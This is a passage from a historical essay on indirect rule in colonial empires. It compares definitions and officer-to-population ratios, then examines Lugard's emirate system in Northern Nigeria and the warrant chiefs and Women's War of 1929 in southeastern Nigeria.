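# Indirect rule: how empires governed through local chiefs, princes and councils

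## What indirect rule was and why empires used it

Indirect rule is a system in which an outside power governs a subject people through local rulers or councils that it recognizes and can remove. The outside power controls the army and foreign relations and has the final say on taxes and laws. A chief, prince, religious head or council acts as the intermediary and does most of the day-to-day governing, such as collecting taxes, judging disputes and allotting land. Under direct rule, the outside power does this work through its own officials and staff it appoints, with no autonomous local ruler in between.

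The term "indirect rule" is most closely associated with British Africa in the first half of the twentieth century. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, Frederick Lugard (1926) turned his method of governing Northern Nigeria through its emirs, or Muslim princes, into a general doctrine. Radford, in *Exhalted Order*, traces the British practice back to agents of the East India Company, who began using it on Indian states in the middle of the eighteenth century. *Lord Lugard*, an appreciation in the journal *Africa*, notes the obvious objection that Lugard had invented little, but credits him with combining recognized rulers, their courts and a reformed tax in a single government.

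### Between direct and indirect rule

Few governments fit either definition exactly. Lord Hailey, a retired Indian civil servant who surveyed British administration across Africa, avoided the phrase "indirect rule" in his 1942 study because it had "no claim to precision."

Naseemullah and Staniland (2016), in *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance*, treat direct and indirect rule as ideal types and place three forms between full independence and full direct rule. Under suzerain rule, the loosest, a prince or tribe owes allegiance to the empire but runs its internal affairs under its own law, and its subjects cannot appeal to imperial law. Under hybrid rule, the empire shares authority with local leaders under a special legal code and keeps its own militia or constabulary in the territory alongside theirs. De jure rule is formally direct, with the ordinary laws and bureaucracy, but a local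 strongman with private armed men, a private jail or control of tax collection decides what happens in practice. One administration could use several forms at once. After Britain annexed the Punjab in 1849, it governed the settled farming districts by a mixture of direct and de jure rule and the tribal areas by hybrid rule, under the same chief commissioner until 1901.

Carl Müller-Crepon, in the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, instead measures indirect rule by how many of the existing institutions and rulers the colonizer replaced. By this measure, the British ruled Africa more indirectly than the French did. About two-thirds of precolonial ruling lines lasted through the colonial period in British colonies, compared with one-third in French ones.

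The two measures can classify the same place differently. In southeastern Nigeria, British officers appointed chiefs who often had no earlier standing as rulers. On an organization chart this looks like indirect rule, since a local man governed in the empire's name. Müller-Crepon puts it closer to direct rule, because the chief's power came from the colonial decree that made him chief. French doctrine favored direct rule, yet French administrators worked through the chiefs of cantons, or groups of villages. Robert Delavignette, a French colonial official, described in a 1940 account how they kept a personal file on each canton chief and gave him good and bad marks (excerpted in Trask's 2004 teaching guide).

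### Few officers and little money

In 1980 the historian and former colonial officer Anthony Kirk-Greene used the phrase "thin white line" to draw attention to how few Europeans had administered British Africa. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, found that barely 3,000 European administrators governed almost 90 million Africans in 33 British, French and Belgian colonies in the late 1930s.

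| Colony | Ruling power | Africans per European administrator, about 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo | France | 5,843 |
| Belgian Congo | Belgium | 15,084 |
| Kenya | Britain | 18,697 |
| Gold Coast (now Ghana) | Britain | 39,219 |
| Sierra Leone | Britain | 47,232 |
| Nigeria | Britain | 56,428 |
| Rwanda | Belgium | 67,108 |
| Niger | France | 203,076 |
| All 33 colonies | | 27,940 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. Richens counted only the officers who ran provinces and districts, leaving out soldiers, doctors, engineers and headquarters staff. The ratios depend heavily on who is counted. Scholars have repeatedly cited a figure of 35,000 Africans per administrator in the Belgian Congo, but it omits 412 European "agents" who mostly took censuses and supervised public works. When Richens included them, the ratio fell by more than half. The population figures are even less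 reliable, because nobody had taken a formal census of the Belgian Congo, Rwanda or Sudan by the mid-1930s, and the numbers for individual colonies within the two French federations are estimates. Bad counting could explain the gap between the Belgian Congo and Kenya, but the gap between Kenya and Niger is too large for that.

Kirk-Greene held that so few officers could govern because of "coercion, collaborators, confidence, and competence," and gave most weight to the officers' confidence and competence. Richens sides with the historians who give most weight to the collaborators. Their view is more plausible, because one officer, however competent, could not assess the tax and hear the disputes of 56,000 people.

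Richens also asked why some colonies were more densely staffed with officers than others. Revenue per head accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Adding the size of the settler population, the number of wage earners and a rough measure of profits sent abroad raises the explained share to about 70 percent, which fits the idea that taking land and pushing people into wage work required closer policing. The number of officers had no clear relation to whether a colony's peoples had lived under centralized states before conquest. With some 30 colonies in the sample, this is weak evidence of no effect, but it suggests that empires did not reliably send extra officers to places without such states. They relied on chiefs there too, and appointed them where none had existed.

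Tight budgets kept the number of colonial officials small. Britain required its colonies to pay their own way. *Taxing colonial Africa* (Gardner 2012) describes this as one of several strategies for lowering the cost of the empire to the British Treasury. Asked in Parliament in May 1934 which colonies supported themselves, the Colonial Secretary answered that every colony without a grant from London met "all recurrent expenditure from local revenue" (Hansard, *Colonies self supporting*). A fall in export prices therefore meant fewer officers. Between 1930 and 1935 the number of administrators fell by about 5 percent in eight British colonies, and by about 15 percent in Nigeria and Kenya. A chief whose salary came out of the tax he collected was cheap by comparison. Officials made such calculations openly. In 1920 Sir Hamilton Grant, who governed the North West Frontier Province of British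 India, questioned a proposed increase in militia pay because he was "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary."

### Ignorance and the fear of revolt

A village head knew who lived in which hut, who had moved away to avoid the tax and whose grandfather had cleared a disputed field. A foreign officer seldom did, and the French federations' policy of moving administrators from colony to colony made such knowledge harder to acquire. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a recent study of armed groups in eastern Congo, describes the same problem. The groups first governed through village chiefs, then took over more of the taxing and judging as they learned the job and gained acceptance. The study concludes that indirect rule is a temporary arrangement of "uninformed or illegitimate rulers." Militias differ from empires, though, and many colonial governments kept their chiefs until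 independence, so lack of knowledge can be only part of the explanation.

Officials' ignorance also made choosing a chief risky. In a passage that Trask reprints, Hailey wrote that the value of native authorities depended on finding out who really held authority before giving anyone legal powers. He named southeastern Nigeria as a place where officials had got this wrong.

Removing rulers who had followers was also risky. Garfias and Sellars, who studied sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Mexico, argue that a move to direct rule risks rebellion both by local elites, who stand to lose their power, and by commoners, who may take advantage of weak local control. In their account, the Spanish Crown could make the change more easily where the population had collapsed, since fewer people were left to rebel. Lugard likewise thought the emirs would endanger the state if he ousted them. He thought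 that as allies they would warn of trouble, because any uprising against the British would overthrow them too.

Rule through chiefs could also divert anger from the colonial government. A British official in the Gold Coast reported in 1930 that any disturbances were always "faction fights." People who might have fought the government were fighting each other, often over who should be chief.

### The parts of the system

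The arrangements differed from colony to colony, but most gave local rulers official recognition. In British Africa, colonial governments legally recognized a chief, or a chief sitting with his council, as the Native Authority for an area. In the larger chiefdoms, a British official called the Resident advised the chief, who had to follow the advice on general policy. Lugard wanted this advice kept out of public view, so the chief issued the resulting orders as his own.

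Tax paid for everything else. Usually it was a head tax, a fixed sum on each adult, or a hut tax on each dwelling. The chief's agents collected it, and in the more developed British systems a share went into a Native Treasury, a separate local budget that paid the chief, his judges and his police. But Hailey noted that most native treasuries could not issue a check without the district officer's countersignature. The tax could be heavy. Kenya's poll tax rose to 16 shillings when a month's wage was six to eight, and the government then cut it to 12. The tax could also help recruit workers. For a time Nyasaland, now Malawi, refunded half the hut tax to a man who could prove a month's paid work for a European.

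The chief's courts applied customary law, which meant whatever rules the courts and chiefs enforced as the group's tradition. These rules could not offend British ideas of humanity or contradict a colonial statute. The chief had police to carry out judgments, but in Lugard's scheme they carried no firearms, and a chief who faced serious resistance had to ask the government for force. He could also assign land to his own people, which in a farming society gave him power over nearly every household. The governor kept the power to take land for public works or commerce and to lease it to outsiders.

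The last limit was the governor's control over succession and removal, and in a sense the others depended on it. Local custom determined the heir, but the governor could refuse to confirm him. The governor could also depose a chief for misrule "or other adequate cause," which left him to decide what was adequate. Lugard wrote that the emirs had accepted all these limits and that, so far as he knew, none resented them. But he had designed the system and could dismiss the emirs, so he was not well placed to learn of any resentment.

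### To whom the chief answered

An intermediary has upward accountability when the outside power can remove him, and downward accountability when the people he governs can. He may have both or only one. In the Gold Coast, people could "destool" a chief by taking away the stool that stood for his office. In a survey for Hailey around 1948, district officers reported destoolings in two-thirds of the colony's Native Authorities. In Kenya, where a 1902 ordinance had directed European officials to appoint the village headmen, the same survey recorded no removals.

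Tax collection shows most clearly why it matters who can dismiss a chief. If only the district officer can, the chief gains by collecting in full and loses little by taking something extra, as long as the officer does not find out. If his own people can dismiss him too, he has to weigh the officer's displeasure against theirs. People may also blame someone other than the official with the power to remove the chief. Lugard saw it as a merit of his system that taxpayers would think the tax was their own ruler's, although the governor had fixed the general rate. Hailey worried about the reverse, chiefs who dodged responsibility by telling people they were only carrying out government orders. The political theorist Mahmood Mamdani later built his account of "decentralized despotism" on chiefs who answered only to their superiors.

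The label "indirect" is therefore less informative about a system than the answers to four questions: who chose the intermediaries, who could remove them, what they had to deliver (money, labor, crops or order), and which decisions stayed with the people themselves. One answer does not necessarily predict the others. A chief from an old ruling family might still have needed to please only the governor, and an elected council might have controlled very little.

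Seven of the ten cases come from colonial Africa: Northern Nigeria, southeastern Nigeria, the customary courts, Sierra Leone, French West and Equatorial Africa, the Congo and Rwanda. The princely states of India and the tribal councils of the United States extend the comparison to other continents. The tenth case is the Ottoman Empire, which governed Christians and Jews through their own religious heads. It is included because a case from outside the colonial world helps separate the effects of delegation from those of colonialism. In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), John Gerring and colleagues point out that feudal monarchies and national governments also have to decide how much authority to delegate.

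## Northern Nigeria: governing through the emirs

When Britain declared a protectorate over Northern Nigeria in 1900, much of it belonged to the Sokoto Caliphate. The Fulani scholar Uthman dan Fodio had founded this Muslim state early in the nineteenth century, in a holy war against the region's Hausa kings. Its caliph, whom the British called the Emir or Sultan of Sokoto, was the political head, religious leader and supreme judge of its emirates. Hogendorn and Lovejoy count twenty-nine of them in *Revolutionary Mahdism and Resistance to Early Colonial Rule in Northern Nigeria* (1979).

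The first British High Commissioner was Frederick Lugard, a clergyman's son born in 1858. According to *Lord Lugard*, he had fought in Afghanistan, the Sudan and Burma before setting off alone for tropical Africa while on sick leave. He later worked for the Imperial British East Africa Company, raised the West African Frontier Force (African troops under British officers) and ran Northern Nigeria until 1906, according to Heussler (1968) in *The British in Northern Nigeria*. After five years as governor of Hong Kong, he returned in 1912 to govern both Northern and Southern Nigeria until 1918 (Heussler 1968).

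### The conquest and the new emirs

For three years the British controlled only part of the protectorate. Sokoto and Kano defied them, and the smaller emirs to the south waited to see who would win. These emirs had already lost their armies to the British, and their peasants had stopped paying taxes. British troops took control of Bornu, an old kingdom outside the Sokoto Caliphate, in 1902. Kano, Zaria and Sokoto submitted early in 1903.

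Sultan Attahiru fled east, and tens of thousands of people appear to have followed him before the British defeated him at Bormi later that year. Most of the Fulani aristocracy submitted, according to a history of the Fulani empire on webPulaaku. The caliph's chief minister, Muhammad al-Bukhari, wrote a defense of those who stayed, arguing that if every Muslim emigrated, the country would become a land of unbelief, so some had a duty to remain in office under Christian rulers, even if doing so looked like treason.

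The British chose the emirs of Sokoto Province from 1903 to 1930, according to Tibenderana (1987) in *The Role of the British Administration in the Appointment of the Emirs of Northern Nigeria*. Historians had generally held that each emirate's kingmakers went on choosing its emir under British rule. The British picked openly loyal men with a hereditary claim, whether or not the kingmakers wanted them. Even the council that nominated the new Sultan in March 1903 was irregular, since only two of the seven members Tibenderana names belonged to Sokoto's electoral council.

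The British could choose emirs themselves without serious unrest because several princes usually had a claim to each throne. Where custom allowed only one heir, they had less choice. Tibenderana cites Tshekedi Khama, a regent in Bechuanaland (now Botswana), who defied British officials and kept his post largely because they had no other legitimate candidate. In Northern Nigeria the British returned the choice to the kingmakers in the early 1930s, when they felt more secure and had found that unpopular emirs were a liability.

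### The Satiru revolt

Satiru was a town of about 5,000 people some 20 kilometers from Sokoto. Poor clerics and their followers had settled it around 1894. They took in escaped slaves and paid no tax to Sokoto before or after the conquest. They expected the Mahdi, a divinely guided leader who in Muslim tradition comes before the end of the world. They believed Jesus would come with him and sweep away oppressive government. In December 1905 an allied community across the border rose against the French, earlier than planned. One of its leaders, the nearly blind cleric Saybu Dan Makafo, escaped to Satiru in January.

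On February 14, 1906, the acting Resident, H. R. Preston-Hillary, rode out to Satiru with a company of mounted infantry. He went ahead of the soldiers, shouting that he had come to talk. The townspeople, most of them carrying hoes and axes, killed him, his assistant, the company's commander and 25 African soldiers. The nearest large British force was far to the south, fighting the Tiv people. Perham (1937) remarked in *Native Administration in Nigeria* that it must have seemed the ideal moment to revolt to the Fulani rulers.

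Nearly all the emirs stayed loyal to the British. The Emir of Kano sent assurances of loyalty, Nupe offered troops, and the Emir of Bauchi arrested and executed a local Mahdi. The two exceptions were the Emir of Gwandu, who secretly encouraged the rebels, and the Emir of Hadeija, who openly defied the British until they defeated him in street fighting.

Ordinary soldiers were less willing than their rulers to fight for the British. On February 17 a Sokoto prince led 3,000 horsemen and foot soldiers against Satiru, but the men refused to attack and retreated in disarray. A Sokoto cleric complained that the conquerors had imposed a poll tax and a cattle tax, "and now they want us to fight their wars for them."

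On March 10, British-led troops and Sokoto levies attacked Satiru. The troops killed about 2,000 people with machine guns and magazine rifles, and Sokoto's cavalry cut down many who fled. The levies marched some 3,000 women and children into servitude in Sokoto, although the British had banned the slave trade. After an Islamic court tried Dan Makafo, the public executioner beheaded him and put his head on a stake in the market. The Sultan cursed anyone who built or farmed on the site. It was still empty at the 120th anniversary, when HumAngle published the article *Still, There Is Nothing Where Satiru Was*.

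A month after the battle, the British removed the Emir of Gwandu and replaced him with Haliru, a prince who had sent them horses and food during the revolt. Haliru dismissed all but one of the old emir's senior officials.

Perham doubted that the emirs had become loyal to Britain in three years. She thought that British military success, above all the capture of Kano, had impressed them, and that they needed British support against their own subjects. Tibenderana adds a religious motive, the duty of Muslim leaders not to lead their people into a rebellion that was bound to fail.

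The rebels' aims also made the emirs' choice easier. In his *Despatch relating to Field Operations* (1907), Lugard called the rising "as much directed against the Emir of Sokoto" as against the British. Lovejoy and Hogendorn's *Revolutionary Mahdism and Resistance to Colonial Rule in the Sokoto Caliphate, 1905–61* likewise describes peasants, fugitive slaves and radical clerics who wanted to overthrow both. An emir who joined them would have helped abolish his own office. Satiru was therefore a weak test of loyalty, because it doesn't show what the emirs would have done if a Fulani prince had led the revolt.

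### From many taxes to one

Lugard described the new tax system to Parliament in his *Memorandum on the Taxation of Natives in Northern Nigeria* (1907). He wrote it just after leaving office and was praising his own work, but he also recorded where the system was not yet established.

Before the conquest, Muslims in most emirates paid a tithe on grain and another on cattle. Non-Muslim subjects paid tribute, often in slaves. There were separate dues on dye pits, weavers, blacksmiths, butchers and markets. Courtiers held villages scattered across the emirate as fiefs and lived in the capital while agents collected the taxes for them. Some rulers sold the right to collect a tax to men who extracted as much as they could. According to Perham, at least three people handled the tribute before the emir received his share.

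A 1904 law gave the government a share of what the chiefs collected but did not limit how much the chiefs could take. A 1906 law defined the permitted taxes and made all others punishable. Lugard merged the old dues into a single "general tax" on each village. Nomadic herders, who had no village, paid a cattle tax of 5 percent instead of the former 10.

A British officer then assessed each village. He started from what it had paid in the past, minus later extortions. He questioned the ruler, the former collectors, the fief-holder and the villagers, and could check their answers against each other. He adjusted the sum if the village had grown richer or poorer. The village headman divided the total among the households according to their means. In Kano, where the staff could not visit every town, the government provisionally kept the old assessment.

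The British also abolished the scattered fiefs, because no fief-holder could live in all of his villages at once. In Kano they grouped other towns around each fief-holder's largest town until the new district could pay as much tax as all his old fiefs together. The most influential chiefs got the districts farthest from the capital. The former fief-holder became a district headman, responsible for tax and order. He had to live in his district but visit the capital at least twice a year so that the emir kept some control over him. Officials relaxed the rule where they met resistance. Kano's 132 headmen still spent part of the year in the city, and in Nupe the fief-holders refused the job and found other occupations.

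Each village headman was to receive a written statement of the village's tax, in Hausa and Arabic. The district headman could not demand more than this sum, and villagers could ask to see the paper if their own headman overcharged them. Village headmen and villagers could both appeal to the Assistant Resident, the British officer in charge of that part of the province. Perham thought complaints to a touring officer were perhaps the least effective safeguard. She put more trust in the village itself, where neighbors knew each other's business too well for anyone to hide an unfair division of the tax.

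### Who got the money

In the settled emirates the government took half of both taxes. The other half went to the Native Administration, meaning the emir and the officials under him. The emir usually received 50 to 60 percent of that half and paid the recognized officials at his court from this share. District headmen shared 30 to 40 percent, and village heads about 10 percent.

In Zaria Province, for example, the general tax came to £6,216, of which the government took £3,209 and the Native Administration £3,007. The tax averaged just under 11 pence for each of the 136,724 adults, at 240 pence to the pound. The government got slightly more than half because the equal split applied only in the Zaria emirate. It took three-quarters in the Birnin Gwari districts and usually more in non-Muslim districts, which had fewer officials to support. Lugard had not yet fixed the emir's portion. If the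 usual proportions had applied to the whole £3,007, the emir would have received about £1,500 to £1,800, the district headmen £900 to £1,200 and the village heads £300.

| Tax | Total | Government | Ruler | District and village heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaria Province, general tax | £6,216 | £3,209 | not yet fixed | not yet fixed |
| Bornu proper, general tax | £13,585 | £6,793 | £4,134 | £2,658 |
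| Sokoto emirate, general tax | £4,459 | £1,115 | £2,230 | £1,114 |
| Sokoto emirate, cattle tax | £8,382 | £4,191 | £3,185 | £1,006 (to herd owners) |

In the Sokoto emirate the government took only a quarter of the general tax, out of regard for the Sultan's position as head of the Muslims. But it also took half of the cattle tax, which raised nearly twice as much there, so its share of the two taxes together was 41 percent.

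Across the protectorate the two taxes came to £126,135, of which the government's share was £67,017. Lugard had to estimate part of this, since Kano, the richest province, had sent him no proper returns. Collecting the money was harder than assessing it, because people in Kano paid chiefly in cowrie shells, about 1,400 to the shilling, which the government had trouble turning into cash. It therefore asked for only a quarter of the Kano emirate's tax, and did not receive even that in full. The government kept all the tolls on trading caravans, which brought in more in 1905–06 than its land revenue did. Ruling through emirs was cheap, but the protectorate's revenue still did not cover its costs, and according to Perham's figures London had given it about £4 million in grants by 1914.

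### Treasuries, courts and advice

At first every official, from the emir down to the village head, lived on a percentage of the tax, so each earned more when more tax came in. Lugard wanted to replace the percentages with salaries. By the time he published *The Dual Mandate* in 1922, fifty Native Treasuries in the north were paying salaries. The treasuries also received market dues and court fines, and they spent their surplus on schools, roads, dispensaries and leper settlements. In 1919 their reserves stood at £486,654.

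Each year the emir and the Resident drew up a budget for the Lieutenant-Governor to approve, but colonial auditors had no control over the accounts. Lugard saw a danger in this independence, because a Resident working with a weak emir might spend large sums without either the emir or the Lieutenant-Governor restraining him.

Muslim judges, called alkalis, applied Islamic law and local custom. The emir had general control of the courts and British officers supervised them, but the judges did not take orders from the emir's executive officials. An emir could punish people only through a regular court. If he was accused of a serious crime, a British court tried him. British supervision could be close in politically sensitive cases. When a cleric at Satiru declared himself the Mahdi in 1904, the acting Resident left the trial to the Sultan's court but told the Sultan to consult him before passing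 any sentence.

British officers took care to make the Resident's "advice" look like the emir's own orders. One of the emir's messengers usually traveled with the District Officer and spoke for him. But emirs had little doubt that their power came from the British. At his installation, an emir received a staff of office and a scroll setting out the conditions of his appointment. He swore on the Koran to obey the governor's lawful commands and to tell the governor if a command was contrary to Islam.

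Lugard held that emirs and British officers belonged to a single government, in which each had defined duties. Even a chief whose birth qualified him to be emir therefore had "no right to place and power" if he failed to do his duty to the state.

### What changed for the emirs and their people

The conquest took away much of an emir's power. He could no longer raise an army, go to war, raid for slaves or invent new taxes. His district headmen now dealt directly with British officers. The Emir of Kano disliked losing this control, though Lugard reported that he had "loyally assisted."

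Emirs became more secure against their own people because the new system weakened two older checks on them. Before the conquest, the caliph, the Sultan of Sokoto, could depose an emir. People could also protest against an oppressive emir or district head by moving away, and Tibenderana notes that such migrations always drew the caliph's attention. Under the British, the Sultan lost his authority over the other emirates. People could still move, and many left the walled towns for small farming hamlets, but they came under the headman of whatever district they entered. Lugard saw it as an advantage that runaway slaves who founded their own villages now had a headman and had to pay tax. Emirs also no longer needed armed followers to stay in power, since the government would put down revolts.

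Some extortion declined after the British abolished tax farming and took tax collection away from the emirs' messengers. Lugard wrote that officers reported "little or no extortion" where the system was working, but those officers were describing their own reforms. He was more cautious in *The Dual Mandate*, writing that preventing oppression still took "ceaseless vigilance." Emirs also kept some older income outside the system, such as death duties and gifts from visiting chiefs. Lugard called the gifts voluntary, but also wrote that people regarded failing to give one as an insult.

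For many people in Sokoto, the reform meant a new tax. Hogendorn and Lovejoy write that neither the poll tax nor the cattle tax had existed there before the conquest, although Lugard listed the cattle tax among the older taxes.

The tax also helped the aristocracy survive the end of slave raiding. Emirs had relied on captives for labor and income. The British stopped the raids and declared that children born after April 1, 1901, were free. They did not free adult slaves outright, but the courts would no longer return runaways, and any slave could claim freedom by applying to a court. Lugard said he meant the tax to give the ruling class "a modest but sufficient income" in place of raiding and extortion. He feared that the whole native administration would collapse without it. He said the tax would also benefit peasants, who could now keep what they grew after paying a fixed sum. Both claims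 can be true, but peasants went on supporting the families who had raided and taxed them before.

### Lugard's defense and his critics

In *The Dual Mandate*, Lugard conceded that to the extent that the Fulani were foreigners, Britain was denying self-government to the Hausa and "supporting an alien caste." He answered that the Fulani were at least closer to the people than Europeans could be, that they were capable rulers, and that no one else could take their place. Some officials had considered restoring the Hausa dynasties that the Fulani had overthrown a century before. Perham thought trying to find those dynasties' heirs might have broken the administration.

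M. Hiskett, who wrote the 1968 introduction to Temple's *Native Races and Their Rulers* (1918), argued that Lugard had misunderstood the state he conquered. Fulani scholars had lived among the Hausa for more than three centuries before the holy war, so "alien" was a poor description. Their leaders had rebelled against the abuses of Hausa kings in the name of Islamic law. Hiskett held that Lugard's officials knew little of this history at first and that their distorted account ended up in *The Dual Mandate*. His correction weakens Lugard's moral case for the conquest, which depended on Fulani tyranny. It also makes keeping the emirs easier to defend, since they were less foreign than Lugard supposed.

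Heussler thought British rule had, on the whole, struck a "wholesome balance" between African and imported standards. Ezekwem, in a review of *The Dual Mandate*, calls Lugard's defense of colonialism racist and paternalistic, and objects that he overlooked the liberty in existing African institutions. The historian Philip Atsu Afeadie doubts that "indirect rule" is a useful concept and prefers "political clientage," a relationship between unequal partners that benefits both. This term fits the emirs after Satiru well, since they supplied tax and order and Britain protected their offices.

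Lugard's worst misjudgment was about who would govern next. He did not trust Western-educated Africans to speak for the majority, and he thought independence was not yet in sight. Perham, too, wrote in 1937 that parliamentary government for Nigeria was very distant. Nigeria became independent in 1960 with a parliamentary government led by Western-educated politicians, for whom indirect rule had made little room. In 1961 Perham admitted that British officials had suffered from "some political myopia," though she still believed that working through existing rulers had softened the shock of conquest.

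Lugard warned in *The Dual Mandate* that a form of rule suited to one people could be as foreign to another as direct British rule. By then the British had extended the northern model to southeastern Nigeria, which had no emirs.

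## Southeastern Nigeria: appointed chiefs and the Women's War of 1929

Most people in southeastern Nigeria were Igbo or Ibibio, and hardly any of them had a single ruler over a whole district. Bende, where the revolt of 1929 began, had more than two hundred "towns," meaning large villages or clusters of small ones. Jones, a British officer who took charge of the district in 1935, writes in *Annual Reports of Bende Division, South Eastern Nigeria, 1905-1912* (1986) that each town considered itself independent.

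### Government without a ruler

For most Igbo the basic political unit was the kindred, a group of families who believed they shared an ancestor. It might have fifty members or two thousand. Perham summarizes a study by the government anthropologist C. K. Meek of one kindred in Nsukka, in northern Igbo country. The oldest man presided and settled disputes together with the other elders. He also led the sacrifices at the founder's shrine and could bar a disobedient man from them. If the head of a man's own family did the same, the man lost the family's protection and the use of its land. When a debtor ignored the elders, masked members of a secret society came and seized his goods.

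Elders of several kindreds sometimes met as a town to deal with feuds, markets or epidemics, but the man who presided seldom had authority outside his own kindred. Age groups carried out public duties and fined members who shirked them. A man could rise through a series of titles by paying fees to the existing holders, and a high title gave him a voice in council whatever his age. Women had their own associations. In Nsukka, titled women supervised other women's conduct, settled their quarrels and helped regulate the markets.

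The details differed from town to town. Ibibio government was broadly similar, though its clans were easier to trace and it had more secret societies. Perham warned that old men probably idealized this system when they described it, and that officials made it look tidier when they wrote it down.

### Chiefs by certificate

A military expedition in 1901–02 brought most of the interior under British control. Officials then grouped the towns under Native Courts. The court at Oloko, for example, covered several Igbo groups and a group of Ibibio speakers. Some court areas held as many as 100,000 people, and a litigant might have to walk twenty or thirty miles to a hearing.

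The government chose the judges and gave each a warrant, or certificate of appointment. Many of these warrant chiefs had real standing in their own small communities. Others were pushy men who had attracted an officer's attention, or rich men who had bribed a mass meeting to choose them. The chiefs took turns sitting in small panels. Outside the court, they summoned the forced laborers who maintained the roads.

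British officers presided over the courts until 1914, when Lugard's reforms removed them to bring the southeast closer to his northern model. Much of their power passed to the court clerk, whom some chiefs addressed as "Master." He was often a stranger to the area and half literate, but he understood the writs and printed forms, and he stayed at the court when the chiefs went home. No British official had mastered Igbo, so officers sent their orders through him.

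Court work was profitable for chiefs and clerks. Litigants' fees and fines funded the chiefs' sitting fees, and a clerk who controlled the summonses and the written record could sell favors to either side. Chiefs could also invent levies. A woman named Nwanyeruwa later testified that Okugo, the warrant chief of Oloko, had collected £20 to build the District Officer a house and another £20 to buy him a young wife. She was sure that the officer had never received a wife. *The Land Has Changed*, a history of farming and gender in eastern Nigeria, includes her testimony and adds that many villagers recognized such frauds but kept quiet for fear of reprisals. Njoku (2005), in *Colonial Political Re-Engineering and the Genesis of Modern Corruption*, treats the warrant chiefs as an example of how colonial rule produced modern corruption in African public service.

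The government had known about many of these problems since 1922, when its Secretary for Native Affairs reported that it was governing through semi-educated outsiders and called the court messengers "licensed libertines." The governor, Hugh Clifford, wanted to revive the original tribal organization wherever possible, but his officers did not know what it had been.

### A new tax and a careless count

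Officials decided that reform required Native Treasuries and a direct tax to fund them. In return, according to Hunt in *Annual Report of the Southern Provinces of Nigeria for the year 1934*, they would abolish forced labor on the roads. They set the tax at about 2.5 percent of a farmer's estimated income. When an official toured the region to explain the plan, warrant chiefs predicted that their people would kill them, and some offered to give up their caps of office.

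In the part of Owerri Province where the revolt later began, officers counted the men in 1926 and let them believe it was only a census. In Warri Province, people boycotted the palm trade and the Native Courts from August 1927 until almost the end of the year. Police patrols ended the boycott, and four people died. The government collected the tax throughout the southeast in 1928 without serious violence. Half the money went to Native Treasuries, but District Officers ran these themselves on behalf of the many groups in their divisions.

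In September 1929 Captain J. Cook took temporary charge of Bende. He thought the tax rolls were poor and ordered a new count that would include wives, children and livestock. Officials wanted these extra figures for the annual statistics and to judge each community's wealth, and did not need them to tax the men. The women remembered what had followed the last count and saw this one as the first step toward taxing them.

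Meanwhile, the price of palm oil was falling. Around Umuahia, near Oloko, one common grade fell by about a fifth during 1929, from 6 shillings 11 pence to 5 shillings 5 pence. New customs duties had also made imported goods more expensive.

### The revolt

On November 23, 1929, Mark Emeruwa, a schoolteacher working for Okugo, came to count Nwanyeruwa's household while she was pressing palm oil. When he told her to count her goats, sheep and people, she asked whether his mother had been counted. They fought, though accounts differ on who attacked whom. The women of Oloko called a meeting and sent palm leaves to neighboring villages as a call for help.

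The next day they went to Okugo's house and "sat on" him, a customary punishment in which women gathered at the home of a man who had wronged them, danced, and sang insulting songs about him, sometimes for days. Okugo's people fought back with sticks and arrows. The women damaged his house and then took their complaint to the District Office at Bende, where more than ten thousand of them gathered. The officer arrested Okugo and threw his cap of office to the crowd. On December 4 a court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison.

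Officials said women would not be taxed, but the women did not believe them, even after fifty women had taken the train to Port Harcourt to question the Resident. Messengers and rumors spread through the markets. By December 11, about ten thousand women had gathered in Aba, a trading town on the railway. A British doctor driving through the crowd hit two women, who later died. Over two days, women looted European stores and a bank and freed the prisoners from the jail, until troops arrived.

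The protests also spread to the Ibibio of Calabar Province, where another junior officer had been counting houses and the pegs for tethering goats. Across the two provinces, women attacked Native Courts in sixteen places and wrecked or burned most of them. They forced chiefs to hand over their caps, but according to Perham they seriously injured no one. At Ahoada the women burned the court but posted guards to protect the District Officer, saying they had no complaint against the government. The women of Oloko sent a telegram to Aba asking the women there to stop the looting.

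Many of the women were sure that soldiers would not fire on them. Some called themselves vultures, birds that people left alone even in the market. On December 15, at Utu Etim Ekpo, soldiers fired rifles and a machine gun at women running toward them, killing 18 and wounding 19.

The worst shooting was at Opobo the next day, according to the casualty list reproduced in The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women's War*; Perham dates it December 17. The District Officer had agreed to meet seven leaders, but the crowd grew to about 1,500. The women made him write down that the government would not tax women, that they did not want men to pay either, and that the local chief should go. They asked for six typed copies, then for envelopes and stamps. The crowd grew angrier, some women struck at the officer with sticks, and the fence in front of his office began to give way. A lieutenant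 shot the women's leader, and his troops fired two volleys. Thirty-one women and one man died. A river ran just behind the crowd, and the list records at least one of the women as drowned.

By December 20 the government had regained control of the area, which had about two million inhabitants and covered about 6,000 square miles. Patrols then imposed collective punishments, which could include burning huts and destroying a whole community's property.

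*The Land Has Changed* puts the total killed at 53 women, and *Warrant Chiefs, Africa* at about 55. These figures are close to the official counts for Utu Etim Ekpo, Opobo and Aba, which add up to 52 people. They may be too low, because *Igbo Women's War* cites oral accounts, compiled by the novelist T. Obinkaram Echewa, of about a hundred deaths in Aba alone. Perham, relying on official records, wrote that the troops had dispersed the crowds in Aba without serious casualties.

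The British called the revolt the Aba Riots, but its Igbo name is *Ogu Umunwanyi*, the Women's War. Van Allen (1975), in *Aba Riots or the Igbo Women's War?*, objects that the British name makes the women invisible. The British name also misplaces the revolt, which began at Oloko.

### The inquiry

In January 1930 two officials investigated the shootings and cleared everyone responsible. After complaints that their inquiry was inadequate, the government appointed a larger commission, made up of the chief justice, a senior Resident, a European lawyer, a merchant and two African barristers. Between March and May the commissioners toured the area and questioned 485 witnesses, including many of the women, often in front of large crowds.

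The commissioners found that the main cause was the belief that the government was about to tax women. They blamed officials for making this plausible by disguising the purpose of the 1926 count. They also considered anger at the members of the Native Courts a significant cause. They recommended that town meetings choose the court members for fixed terms instead of life, and that Okugo and Emeruwa receive free pardons.

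No officer was punished for the shootings. Nigeria's Legislative Council voted 35 to 2 against a motion to punish those the commission had censured. The Colonial Secretary declined to say that any of the firing had been unnecessary. But he called the tax "injudicious and premature" because the government had imposed it on people whose society it had not studied.

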